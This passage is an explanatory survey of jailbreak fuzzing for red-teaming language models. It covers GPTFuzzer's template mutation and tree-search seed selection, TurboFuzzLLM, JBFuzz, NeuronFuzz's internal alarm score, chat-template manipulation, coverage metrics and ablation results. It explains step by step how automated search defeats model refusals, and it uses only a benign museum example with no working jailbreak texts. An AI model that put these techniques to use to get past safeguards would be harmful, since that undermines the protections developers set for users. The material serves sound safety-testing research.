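# Jailbreak fuzzing as a red-teaming practice: breadth, realism and coverage claims

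## Fuzz testing, jailbreaks and red teaming

Jailbreak fuzzing automatically tests a language model's refusals. A program takes prompts that people wrote to get around those refusals, varies them, sends each variant to the model and keeps the ones that work. The method takes its name and structure from fuzz testing, which software engineers have used since about 1990 to find bugs by feeding programs unexpected input. People who use jailbreak fuzzing regard it as a form of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does.

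### Jailbreaks and templates

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and companies that build products on these models can add their own restrictions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request that its training or configuration should have made it refuse.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuzzer for jailbreaks and divides a jailbreak prompt into two parts. The harmful question is the forbidden request itself, and the jailbreak template is reusable text with a slot for any harmful question. Inserting the question into the slot gives the complete jailbreak prompt.

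For example, suppose a museum configures its chatbot never to give away the answers to the children's treasure hunt. The "harmful" question is "Where is the bronze owl?", and the chatbot refuses to answer if a child asks outright. A template would have the form "[text that sets up a situation in which answering seems appropriate] [QUESTION]". The template doesn't mention the owl, so a child who finds one that works can reuse it to ask about the silver key.

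Templates and questions are independent, so a tester can pair every template with every question. Yu and colleagues combined 77 templates with 100 questions to get 7,700 prompts. They left out templates that worked only for a particular question, and they rewrote templates meant for a longer conversation as single messages so that each attempt would take only one query. This simplifies the testing but leaves out attacks that depend on several turns of conversation.

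### Red teaming by people and by programs

AI developers took the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity, and its meaning is still unsettled. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", without specifying whether a person or a program does the attacking. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners, describes red teaming more narrowly as a limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual activity. But a researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used the term for one language model attacking another.

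By 2022, both people and programs were being used to red-team language models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had people attack models of three sizes and released the 38,961 attacks they wrote. Models trained on human feedback were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types showed no such trend. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an automated method in which one model writes test cases, the target model (the model under test) answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. A template fuzzer falls between the two approaches because people write its starting templates and a program does the rest.

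In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft staff draw on their experience with more than 100 products to conclude that automation helps cover more of the risks and that human involvement remains crucial. They also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the practice for narrowing to flaws in individual models at the expense of the wider system of models, users and surroundings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Jailbreak fuzzing is open to the charge of narrowness because it usually studies one message to one model and the reply.

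### How software fuzzing works

Fuzz testing began as a project in a graduate operating systems course in autumn 1988, according to its inventors' website, UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*. Miller, Fredriksen and So published the results in 1990 in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They fed random characters to utilities, the small standard programs that come with Unix, and could crash 25–33% of them on any version they tried. This crude method still found bugs when Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the exercise in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021). On Linux, 9 of 74 utilities crashed or hung, as did 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on MacOS.

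Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" the expected one, which is to say that it contains inputs the programmers may not have planned for. Most fuzzers today do more than send random characters. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* documents a widely used fuzzer whose predecessor, AFL, was the model for GPTFuzzer. Applied to a program that opens image files, its procedure runs roughly like this:

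1. **Seeds.** The tester supplies a few starting inputs, here some valid image files, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. **Selection.** The fuzzer takes a file from the queue.
3. **Mutation.** It changes the file automatically, for instance by flipping bits, overwriting numbers with values known to cause trouble, deleting or duplicating blocks, or splicing two files together.
4. **Execution.** It runs the program on each changed file and watches what happens.
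5. **Keeping.** If a changed file sends the program along a route through its code that no earlier file triggered, the fuzzer adds that file to the queue as a new seed. It then returns to the selection step.

The fuzzer keeps such a file even if the program handled it correctly. For example, a mutation might damage the image's header and send the program into a repair routine that none of the seeds had reached. The damaged file then becomes a seed, and mutating it further may expose a bug in that routine that the fuzzer would have been very unlikely to find with a single mutation of a valid image.

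Before fuzzing a program, the tester normally adds small instructions that record which routes it takes. Manès and colleagues call a fuzzer with this partial view of the program's internals "grey-box". A "black-box" fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, while a "white-box" fuzzer analyses the program's internal logic to construct its inputs.

Speed makes up for much of the blindness. The AFL++ documentation recommends more than 500 runs per second, and its sample status screen shows 27.4 million runs in about eight and a half hours. But speed doesn't help everywhere. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* that fuzzers stall where inputs must obey complex rules of structure or meaning, and that experts can restart progress with better seeds or a change of strategy. Ordinary prose has to obey such rules, and flipping bits in a paragraph mostly produces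 gibberish, so GPTFuzzer has a language model rewrite its templates instead.

### The missing crash

The Wisconsin group counted a test as a failure if the program crashed or hung. Any other program passed, even if it responded nonsensically or exited without a message. AFL++ similarly records a crash when the program receives a fatal signal from the operating system and a hang when it exceeds a time limit, so neither method requires anyone to read and judge the output.

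Fuzzers can detect failures other than crashes. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, mentions sanitizers and differential testing. Sanitizers are checks built into a program to catch errors such as illegal memory access, while differential testing compares how different programs handle the same input. Manès and colleagues use the term "bug oracle" for any program that decides whether a run has broken the rules. These oracles catch subtler faults than a crash, but they still rely on conditions a programmer can write down exactly.

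A chat model produces fluent text whether it refuses or gives a forbidden answer, so the failure lies in what the text means and not in a malfunction that the operating system could detect. When Yu and colleagues labelled answers by hand, they found intermediate cases. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model played the role that the prompt asked for but withheld the forbidden content, and as a jailbreak if it supplied the content along with a warning. Vocabulary is also a poor guide. One of their examples recommends assembling a skilled team and planning carefully, which sounds like management advice unless the reader knows that the question was about something illegal.

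A jailbreak fuzzer needs a judge, which is a program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Judges make mistakes, and every mistake affects the fuzzer's count of successes.

Another complication is that chat models usually pick their words partly at random. AFL++ measures how consistently a program behaves when given the same input twice, and most programs score 100%. A chat model, however, may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) address this by drawing five answers to each prompt from a stand-in model and counting the prompt as a success only if the judge finds all five unsafe.

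### The missing code coverage

Conventional fuzzers also measure how much of a program's code they have run. This is useful because ordinary software has many branches, and different inputs follow different ones. The software that runs a language model performs much the same arithmetic on different numbers, whether the prompt asks for a recipe or attempts a jailbreak. Code coverage would therefore come close to its maximum after a few prompts, and testers would learn almost nothing from it after that.

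The nearest substitute is neuron coverage, which looks at the numbers. Its general form is

$$\text{coverage}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \varphi\big(f(u, D)\big)$$

where *f* is the network, *D* the set of test inputs and *U* the set of units into which the tester divides the network. In the simplest version each unit is a single neuron, and φ equals 1 if the neuron's output reaches a chosen threshold on at least one test input, and 0 otherwise. If 600 neurons out of 1,000 reach it, coverage is 0.6.

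Higher coverage may not mean a better test. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five language models. The criteria tracked simple kinds of diversity in most configurations. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs containing noise, which suggests that coverage is far more sensitive to novelty than to failure. Using coverage to guide test generation raised the yield of adversarial inputs by a few per cent.

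*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) is more hopeful. It found significant differences in neuron coverage between ordinary queries and jailbreak attempts, and proposed using them to detect attacks and to decide which test cases to run first. The two results are compatible. Jailbreak prompts are unusual text, so a measure that detects unusual text will separate them from ordinary queries, but it won't show which of them succeed or how many others remain to be found. Neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internals. GPTFuzzer works without that access, as does anyone testing a commercial model from outside.

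The loss affects the search as well as the final report. AFL++ keeps inputs that reach new code even if they cause no crash, and builds later inputs from them. GPTFuzzer keeps a new template only if it produces a jailbreak, so it discards near misses but keeps successful templates that closely resemble their parents.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

Papers on jailbreak testing still use the word "coverage", but seldom for executed code. At least three meanings are in circulation.

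*Code coverage* is the share of a program's code or branches that the tests have run. Code counts as covered even if it ran without a failure.

*Category coverage* measures how many kinds of harm the successful prompts span. Hu and colleagues pair 14 categories of unsafe content with eight languages, making 112 combinations. They generate up to 10,000 prompts for each combination and count the successful ones, excluding any too similar to an earlier success. A combination is covered if the count exceeds 1,000, and the coverage score is the fraction of combinations covered. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler score, the number of threat categories out of six that the search activates.

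Under the stricter measure, a category in which the model withstood all 10,000 attempts scores the same as a category that nobody tested, so a very safe model would produce very low "coverage". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a high value can indicate either a better attack method or a less safe model. Readers who assume the software meaning of coverage, in which a passed test counts towards the total, will misread the number.

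*Attack coverage* is the share of possible attacks that a search has examined. People tend to mean this when they ask whether a model has been thoroughly tested, but it is the hardest to calculate because nobody can list every text that might get past a model's refusals. Researchers can only measure coverage of a smaller, defined set of attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), which deals with attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, reports the fraction of techniques in a taxonomy that produced at least one success. By this measure, an attacker who breaks many test scenarios with a single trick has low coverage despite a high attack success rate (the share of attack goals for which a judge finds a success). The coverage figure doesn't account for techniques missing from the taxonomy.

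Yu and colleagues appeal to coverage in this last sense when they argue for automation. They say that people who write prompts by hand overlook things and have biases, and that an automated system can explore a broader range of weaknesses. That may well be right, but the number of variants can't prove it, because a thousand rewordings of one template may all use the same technique.

Even in ordinary software, where code coverage is available, an unsuccessful search proves little. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) points out that a vulnerability may still exist after a fuzzer has run for a year without finding one. It proposes estimating the discovery probability, the chance that the next test input reveals a type of failure not yet seen. Jailbreak fuzzing usually stops after a set number of queries even if it has not succeeded, so the same problem arises after a much shorter run.

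### Cheap variants and real misusers

A conventional fuzzer does not need realistic inputs. If a corrupted image crashes a program, an attacker can send exactly those bytes, even if no ordinary user would have made such a file. The same argument can be made for jailbreak fuzzing, since anyone who obtains a working template can paste it in. Variants also expose shallow repairs. Yu and colleagues took a template that no longer worked on an updated version of ChatGPT and made it work again by adding text at the beginning.

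Practitioners writing in *Attack Atlas* (2024) found that well-known automated methods lacked diversity and drifted from the intended goal, and they asked for tools that create attacks like those seen in the real world. Hu and colleagues score resemblance to real users' prompts separately from success, and report that improving one often reduces the other. The researchers interviewed in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* wanted tests to include multi-turn conversations. A common motive among them was having watched users get around safeguards and share the results online.

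How realistic jailbreak fuzzing is depends largely on the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. An attacker with a script and a free afternoon may behave much like a fuzzer, while one with a specific aim may use no template and keep rephrasing the request until the model answers. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about either attacker's behavior by testing thousands of automatically generated prompts.

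## How a template fuzzer searches for jailbreaks

GPTFuzzer applies the fuzzing loop to jailbreak templates. Yu and colleagues released it in 2023, and a version named LLM-Fuzzer came out in 2024. Later tools change only parts of this loop.

### One round of the search

The fuzzer starts from a pool of 77 templates that people had written and posted online. In each round it selects one template and has a language model rewrite it. The new version must keep the slot for the question. The fuzzer puts a harmful question into the slot, sends the prompt to the target model and passes the answer to the judge, a small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on answers they had labelled by hand. If the judge classifies the answer as a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it. The rounds continue until the fuzzer reaches its query limit or another stopping condition.

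Suppose a tester runs the fuzzer against the museum chatbot with the question "Where is the bronze owl?" One of the 77 seeds fails as written, but a rewritten version gets the chatbot to name the hiding place. That version joins the pool, and later rounds can mutate it again. After many rounds, the pool holds the original seeds and several generations of successful rewrites.

GPTFuzzer can run this loop on one question or on many. With one question, it stops at the first success. With many, it tries each new template on every question and gives the template a score from 0 to 1, the share of questions on which it succeeded. Any template that scores above 0 joins the pool. One round on 100 questions therefore takes 100 queries, so the 50,000 queries that Yu and colleagues allowed for this mode were enough to test 500 new templates.

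A round in the second mode gives the fuzzer more information. With a single question, a near miss counts the same as any other failure. With 100 questions, the fuzzer keeps a template that succeeds on only three of them, and a later mutation may improve it.

### Choosing which seed to mutate

Some templates work far better than others against a given model, so a fuzzer that picks them at random, or takes them in turn, spends many of its queries on weak ones. But if it always picks the template with the best record so far, it may never find out that a neglected one is better. Mathematicians study this dilemma as the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. One standard solution, the upper confidence bound or UCB rule, gives every seed a score and selects the highest:

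$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward that the seed's mutations have earned, *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has selected this seed, and *c* is a constant that the tester chooses. The first term favours seeds whose mutations have earned high rewards. The second is a bonus that shrinks each time the fuzzer selects the seed, so it favours seeds that the fuzzer has selected less often.

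To see how the terms trade off, take *c* = 0.5 as an illustration and suppose that 100 rounds have passed. A seed with a mean reward of 0.6 after 40 tries scores

$$0.6 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{41}} \approx 0.84$$

while a seed with a mean of only 0.3 after two tries scores

$$0.3 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{3}} \approx 1.18$$

The fuzzer selects the second seed despite its worse results, because two tries are too few to rule it out. If the pool held only these two seeds and the second one's mean stayed at 0.3, the fuzzer would select it six times in a row before the first seed had the higher score again. An untried seed would score about 1.52, so the fuzzer would select it before either of them.

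A larger *c* makes the fuzzer choose rarely tried templates more often, relative to those that have worked before. At *c* = 0 the bonus vanishes and the fuzzer repeats whichever template has worked best so far.

### Keeping the search from settling on one family

Yu and colleagues saw that under this rule, the fuzzer keeps returning to a seed that succeeds early, so the search can concentrate on that seed's descendants and leave better seeds unexplored. When they drew family trees of the templates produced under different selection rules, the tree for the UCB rule was extremely lopsided.

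Their remedy, MCTS-Explore, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more effort on promising branches of a tree of options. The fuzzer arranges its templates in a tree. The human-written seeds are children of a common root, and each successful mutation is a child of the template it came from. To select a seed, the fuzzer starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest score. The scoring formula is nearly the same as before, but it counts visits to each branch. The fuzzer repeats this step until it reaches a template with no children.

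In its ordinary form this procedure would cause two problems. It selects only templates at the ends of branches, so a template that had produced one successful child would never again be mutated directly. It can also keep descending into the same family, as the UCB rule does. Yu and colleagues made a change for each:

- At every step down the tree, the fuzzer has a fixed probability of stopping and selecting the template it has just reached. Parents and grandparents therefore stay in play.
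- A success earns less credit the further down the tree it occurs. The fuzzer subtracts a penalty for each step of the path, but never lets a success count for less than a set minimum.

The rule for credit is

$$\text{credit} = \max(\text{reward} - \alpha L,\ \beta)$$

where *L* is the length of the path from the root to the selected template, counting both ends, α is the penalty per step and β is the minimum. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, again as an illustration, a reward of 0.8 on a path of length 3 earns 0.5. On a path of length 7 the same reward would fall to 0.1, so the minimum applies and it earns 0.2. The fuzzer adds this credit to the record of every template along the path. As a family grows deeper, the average of the whole branch tends to fall, and branches that the fuzzer has explored less come to the front.

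This rule measures the distance between two templates only by their descent. The fuzzer doesn't compare their wording, and separate families can still converge on the same approach.

### Five ways to rewrite a template

For each mutation, GPTFuzzer asks a language model, in the original experiments ChatGPT, to carry out one of five rewriting tasks:

- *Generate* writes a new template in the style of the old one but with different content. A template built around a scene on a sailing ship might become one set in a space station.
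- *Crossover* combines two templates into one.
- *Expand* adds a few sentences to the beginning of a template. Yu and colleagues put the new text there because the language model often failed to insert it in the middle when told to.
- *Shorten* condenses long sentences, which also helps when a prompt is close to the target model's length limit.
- *Rephrase* changes the wording and tries to keep the meaning.

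Generate and crossover are meant to bring in new material, while the other three refine the existing text. The rewriting model chooses its words partly at random, so applying the same task to the same seed gives a different result each time. A fuzzer can therefore keep reusing a good seed and still get new variants.

All five tasks leave the harmful question unchanged, so it appears in the prompt in plain words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword filter could reject such prompts, and that the large number of queries could get a tester blocked.

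### What each part contributes

Yu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component at a time, to find out which parts of the design matter. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, because the alternatives were too easy to jailbreak. On the ChatGPT of the time and on Vicuna-7B, an open model from the same year, the best human-written template succeeded on 99 of 100 questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template succeeded on 20, and 47 of the 77 templates succeeded on none.

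Each version of the fuzzer in the table below could use up to 50,000 queries on the same 100 questions. The first column of figures gives the share of questions on which the best single template succeeded, and the second gives the share on which at least one of the best five did.

| Version | Best template | Best five together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human-written templates, no fuzzing | 20% | 47% |
| Full GPTFuzzer | 60% | 87% |
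| UCB rule instead of tree search | 55% | 81% |
| Random selection | 37% | 55% |
| Selection in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Crossover only | 47% | 72% |
| Expand only | 39% | 65% |
| Generate only | 37% | 55% |
| Rephrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Shorten only | 23% | 49% |

Some of these differences are large enough to take seriously. The best template's success rate was 37% with random selection and 55% with the UCB rule, which learns from past results. Using all five mutations gave 60%, compared with 47% for crossover, the best single mutation. Shortening alone barely improved on the human-written templates.

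The evidence for the tree search is weaker. It beat the UCB rule by five questions in 100, but Yu and colleagues report only one figure for each version, with no repeat runs to show how much the result varies by chance. Another of their experiments suggests it may vary quite a lot. They ran the full fuzzer with the same budget from four different starting pools, and the best template's success ranged from 47% to 60%. The 30 seeds that had worked on at least one question led to 47%, while the 47 seeds that had worked on none led to 53%. If worse seeds can lead to a result six points higher, a five-point lead isn't much evidence that one selection rule is better than another.

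The experiment also does not show whether all five mutations are necessary. Testing each one alone shows that none is sufficient, but a fuzzer with four of them might do as well as one with five. Finding out would require runs that each omit one mutation.

### Carrying templates over to other models

A template that works on one model may work on another, which matters to a tester who can send only a few queries to a commercial system. Yu and colleagues tested this by fuzzing ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B at once. They tried each new template with 100 questions on each model, which took 300 queries, and added it to the pool only if it succeeded on at least one question on all three. The total budget of 80,000 queries was enough to test about 267 templates.

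They then tried the best five on 100 new questions, using the original three models and nine others not used in the search. At least one of the five succeeded on over 90% of the questions for Claude 2, over 60% for GPT-4 and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time), and around 80% for Llama-2-70B, a larger version of one of the original three.

Human-written templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG, which uses the internals of open models to compute strings of characters that weaken refusals. Masterkey, an earlier technique in which a language model rewrites a successful human template, did about as well as the human-written templates. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its lack of feedback and varied mutations. Feedback probably helps, as the poor results of random selection also suggest. But the Masterkey test used five rewrites, while the fuzzer had chosen its five templates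 from hundreds, so some of the fuzzer's advantage may come from having made more attempts.

### Spending fewer queries

GPTFuzzer uses many queries, and two tools from 2025 try to reduce the number in different ways. In *TURBOFUZZLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a version they built at Amazon Web Services after finding two problems with the original. Successive templates tended to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the hard ones. GPTFuzzer also tried every template on every question, even when it was clear from the first few dozen answers that the template didn't work.

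TurboFuzzLLM uses fewer queries on ineffective templates by trying the questions in random order and dropping a template if the first tenth produce no jailbreak. With 200 questions, a useless template then takes 20 queries instead of 200. The fuzzer may drop a template that would have worked on a question it never reached, so Goel and colleagues added a "mutation" that leaves a template unchanged, which lets the fuzzer try it again in a later round.

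The fuzzer also has ten mutations instead of five. Two of the new ones insert fixed text that makes a refusal less likely. Another adds material at the end of a template, and the remaining two give the rewriting model examples of successful templates and prompt it to apply the same kind of change to other templates. The fuzzer learns which mutations tend to work on the descendants of each seed, whereas GPTFuzzer doesn't tailor its choice of mutation to the seed.

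Goel and colleagues gave both fuzzers 4,000 queries for 200 questions, an average of 20 per question. On GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM found a jailbreak for 98% of the questions and GPTFuzzer for 28%. On GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 100% and 58%, and on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo both fuzzers reached 100%. These percentages count a question if any template found during the search succeeded on it, so they are more generous than the success rate of the best single template. When Goel and colleagues tried the GPT-4o templates on 100 new questions, the best one succeeded on 69% and the best five together on 92%.

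Their ablation removes features one by one, a kind of test the earlier paper lacked. On GPT-4o, success fell from 98% to 76% without the new selection rules and to 54% without the new mutations. Removing only the rule for abandoning failing templates cut it to 31%, nearly as low as GPTFuzzer's rate. Much of GPTFuzzer's low success rate therefore reflects the tight budget. Trying one template on all 200 questions takes 200 queries, so 4,000 queries allow only 20 complete trials, compared with the 500 that Yu and colleagues allowed.

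*JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) keeps the fuzzing loop but replaces its slow components. The published templates had become well known, and developers had probably trained newer models to resist them, so Gohil had ChatGPT write new seeds on themes that earlier research had found effective. *JBFuzz* mutates a template by swapping some words for synonyms of the same part of speech. This produces about 389 templates per second, compared with fewer than one when a language model did the rewriting. A lightweight program also replaces the slower judge. It converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then classifies the list.

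JBFuzz found a jailbreak for each of the 100 questions on eight of nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0. On the ninth, Llama-2-7B-Chat, it found jailbreaks for 91. It averaged about seven queries per question and spent 94% of its running time waiting for the target model to reply. Gohil counts these successes without assessing how useful the answers would be to someone who meant harm.

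JBFuzz may have done little searching to get these results. On Gemini 2.0, 97% of all the prompts it sent succeeded. In the published algorithm, a success raises the chance of selecting the same seed again, but the mutated template doesn't enter the pool, so each attack is only one round of synonym swaps away from a seed. When nearly every lightly edited seed works, the success is mostly due to whatever wrote the seeds.

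The comparison of selection rules supports the same conclusion. Against GPT-3.5, Gohil found that random choice, UCB and two other rules all reached 100%, in between 435 and 624 rounds. A fifth rule reached only 88%. This is consistent with the large effect of selection that Yu and colleagues measured on Llama-2, because selection can't improve results much when almost any seed works.

### Feedback from inside the model

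A fuzzer struggles against a model that resists nearly everything, because almost every query ends in a refusal and the refusals look much alike. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by examining the target model's internals. The method needs the model's weights, so it suits developers, auditors, or an attacker who practises on an open model.

They first look for neurons whose activity distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. To make sure that these neurons respond to the request and not to the style of the text around it, they include pairs of prompts in which the same jailbreak template surrounds a harmful question in one and a harmless question in the other. A simple classifier then combines the activity of the selected neurons into one number, the alarm score:

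$$S = \text{sigmoid}(w^{\top}z + b)$$

Here *z* lists the neurons' rescaled activity, the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A bare harmful question scores close to 1 and a harmless one close to 0.

Wrapping a harmful question in a jailbreak template tends to lower the score, and by more when the attack succeeds. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, successful attacks averaged 0.56 and failed ones 0.94. Xu and colleagues also sorted 4,000 prompts by score for each of three models and found more successful jailbreaks in the groups with lower scores. The fuzzer can therefore rank refused prompts by how close each came to working, information that GPTFuzzer discards.

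The score is available once the model has read the prompt, before it starts writing its answer. The fuzzer can also calculate which words in the template affect the score most, and a small language model suggests replacements for them. The fuzzer keeps GPTFuzzer's tree search for choosing which template to work on next.

NeuronFuzz found jailbreaks for all 100 test questions on three of five open models. On the two most resistant, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, it found them for 96% and 76% of the questions. Xu and colleagues ran LLM-Fuzzer on the same questions, and it reached 93% to 100% on the first three models but only 48% and 49% on the resistant two. LLM-Fuzzer still did much better than the 64 public templates NeuronFuzz used as seeds, none of which worked on GPT-OSS-20B for any question. Mutation evidently makes templates that no longer work as written somewhat effective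 again, even on a model released two years after GPTFuzzer.

LLM-Fuzzer needed between 180 and 304 complete answers from the target for each question it solved, while NeuronFuzz needed one, to confirm its result. But NeuronFuzz only cut the time per success roughly in half, because it also has to calculate the alarm score and choose words.

The extra information raised NeuronFuzz's success rate in an ablation on GPT-OSS-20B. With 100 rounds per question, the full method solved 99% of questions. Choosing the words at random reduced this to 21%, and also relying on a plain verdict of success or failure reduced it to 4%. The 4% figure understates what a fuzzer can do with plain verdicts, since LLM-Fuzzer solved 48% with them. The reduced version of NeuronFuzz could replace only a few words at a time, whereas LLM-Fuzzer rewrites whole templates and can make a large enough change to succeed by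 chance.

Someone without access to a model's weights can still attack it with templates that NeuronFuzz developed on another model. Xu and colleagues optimised templates on two open models and tested them on six models that they could reach only through a paid interface. The best template succeeded on 44% of questions on average, and the best five together on 60%. Results varied widely between models, with the best five succeeding on 98% of questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37% for Gemini 3 Flash and 29% for Grok 4.5, which came out in July 2026. The models' age doesn't fully explain the difference, since the best five also succeeded on 96% of questions for LongCat-2.0, which came out in June 2026.

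### Varying the format around the message

"Template" can also mean the chat template, the fixed format that software wraps around a user's message before a chat model reads it. It contains markers that show who is speaking and where each message ends, any standing instructions, and a cue for the model to start its answer. Developers train a model on one particular format, and its tendency to refuse may depend partly on that format being present.

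*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) fuzzes this format and leaves the user's message unchanged. Its mutations alter the standing instructions, add fake earlier conversation, relabel the speakers, change the boundary markers or rewrite the cue at the end. Too much damage to the format makes a model produce nonsense, so after each change the fuzzer also checks how accurately the model answers ordinary multiple-choice questions. It favours formats that weaken refusals while keeping those answers accurate.

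Across twelve open models, the best format the fuzzer found succeeded on an average of 90.5% of 520 harmful questions, and the best five together succeeded on 98.2%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 1.1% on average, compared with more than 9.5% for an earlier method that deleted the format or replaced it entirely.

These figures apply to attackers who can edit the format, which anyone running an open model on their own computer can do. Users of a hosted chatbot can't, because the company's servers apply the format after the message arrives. Someone with full control of a model may also have other ways to remove its refusals, such as retraining it. The results are therefore most relevant to people who distribute open models or build services on them, and they are weak evidence of what an ordinary user could achieve.

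Shen and colleagues also tried an indirect version that imitates chat formatting inside an ordinary message, which any user could send. Its success rate averaged 90% on five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This attack differs from the one in the main experiment because the real format stays in place around the imitation.

### Why the rankings disagree

Each of these papers reports that its own tool beats earlier ones, but the ranking of the older tools varies from paper to paper. Goel and colleagues found TurboFuzzLLM far ahead of GPTFuzzer. When Shen and colleagues ran both on their twelve models, GPTFuzzer was slightly ahead. Its best template scored about 69%, compared with 68% for TurboFuzzLLM's, and its best five scored 89%, compared with 84%.

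GPTFuzzer's own results also vary with the conditions, as four experiments show:

| Experiment | Target model | Effort allowed | What counts as success | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50,000 queries for 100 questions | The best template works | 60% |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 templates, each on 520 questions | The best template works | 42% |
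| Shen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 queries for each of 50 questions | Any template works | 30% |
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4,000 queries for 200 questions | Any template works | 28% |

Much of the disagreement over TurboFuzzLLM comes from how experimenters limit each fuzzer's effort. Its greatest advantage is that it doesn't waste queries on bad templates. In the large comparison by Shen and colleagues, each fuzzer could produce 100 templates and every template was tried on all 520 questions, so TurboFuzzLLM gained nothing by stopping early. When they limited the number of queries per question instead, it regained its lead over GPTFuzzer. With 100 queries for each of 50 questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat, TurboFuzzLLM solved 33 and GPTFuzzer solved 15, while TemplateFuzz, which had greater access, solved 47.

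A tester who pays for each query therefore has good reason to prefer TurboFuzzLLM to GPTFuzzer. These experiments give no clear reason to switch for a tester who can afford to run every template on every question and wants a few that work widely.

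## How much variety the search produces

The number of attacks a fuzzer tries is much smaller than its query count. For example, Yu and colleagues allowed GPTFuzzer 50,000 queries, enough for only about 500 templates.

Even 500 is an upper limit on the number of distinct attacks, because all the templates descended from 77 seeds and several of the mutations only reword existing text. Suppose one template presents the museum's treasure hunt as a bedtime story and another tells the same story in shorter sentences. These count as two templates, but they share the same idea, so a chatbot that learns to resist the story will probably resist both.

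A high success rate doesn't rule out repetition among the prompts a fuzzer produces. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues removed every seed that had worked on any question. This left only one template for Vicuna-7B, so everything the fuzzer produced in that run descended from it. The best descendant still succeeded on around 40% of the questions, and the best five together succeeded on more than 65%.

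### What narrows the range

The seeds are the most obvious constraint on variety. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that although one of their mutations writes new templates, "the degree of innovation within these templates is still limited". They add that the results often share expressions or structures, which makes it very hard to discover new patterns of attack. Every mutation starts from existing text, and most ask the rewriting model for something similar. Crossover can combine two known tricks, but nothing in the procedure requires a new one.

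The question-specific templates that Yu and colleagues left out of the pool included one that splits a forbidden phrase between two characters in a dialogue. Leaving it out was practical, but it also removed the technique of breaking a request into pieces from the pool.

The single-message format also excludes attackers who begin with harmless questions and adapt to each reply. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* that developers have become better at blocking single-message attacks, and that attacks spread over a conversation remain largely unexplored.

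GPTFuzzer leaves the harmful question unchanged, so it also can't find attacks that alter the question, however long it runs. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses several of these, including putting the request in the past tense, rewriting it in technical jargon and drawing its sensitive words as pictures made of keyboard characters. But Xu and colleagues also keep the question fixed in NeuronFuzz, with good reason, so that a success reflects a failure of the model's safeguards and not a change in what the prompt asks for. If a mutation turned "Where is the bronze owl?" into "Where do museums like to hide things?", the chatbot could answer without revealing where the owl is.

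The reward scores further narrow the range of templates. A template with an unfamiliar trick that succeeds on two questions out of 100 scores 0.02, while a light rewording of a proven template may score 0.50. The tree search penalises long lines of descent but not similar wording.

Testers who want to succeed with few queries also have a reason to start from fewer seeds. Yu and colleagues took the 46 questions on which every human-written template had failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat and allowed up to 500 queries for each. Starting from all 77 seeds, the fuzzer solved 43 of the questions and used 178 queries on average. Starting from only the five most successful seeds, it solved all 46 with an average of 22 queries, about an eighth as many, but the search lost whatever variety the other 72 seeds contained.

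### Distance between texts

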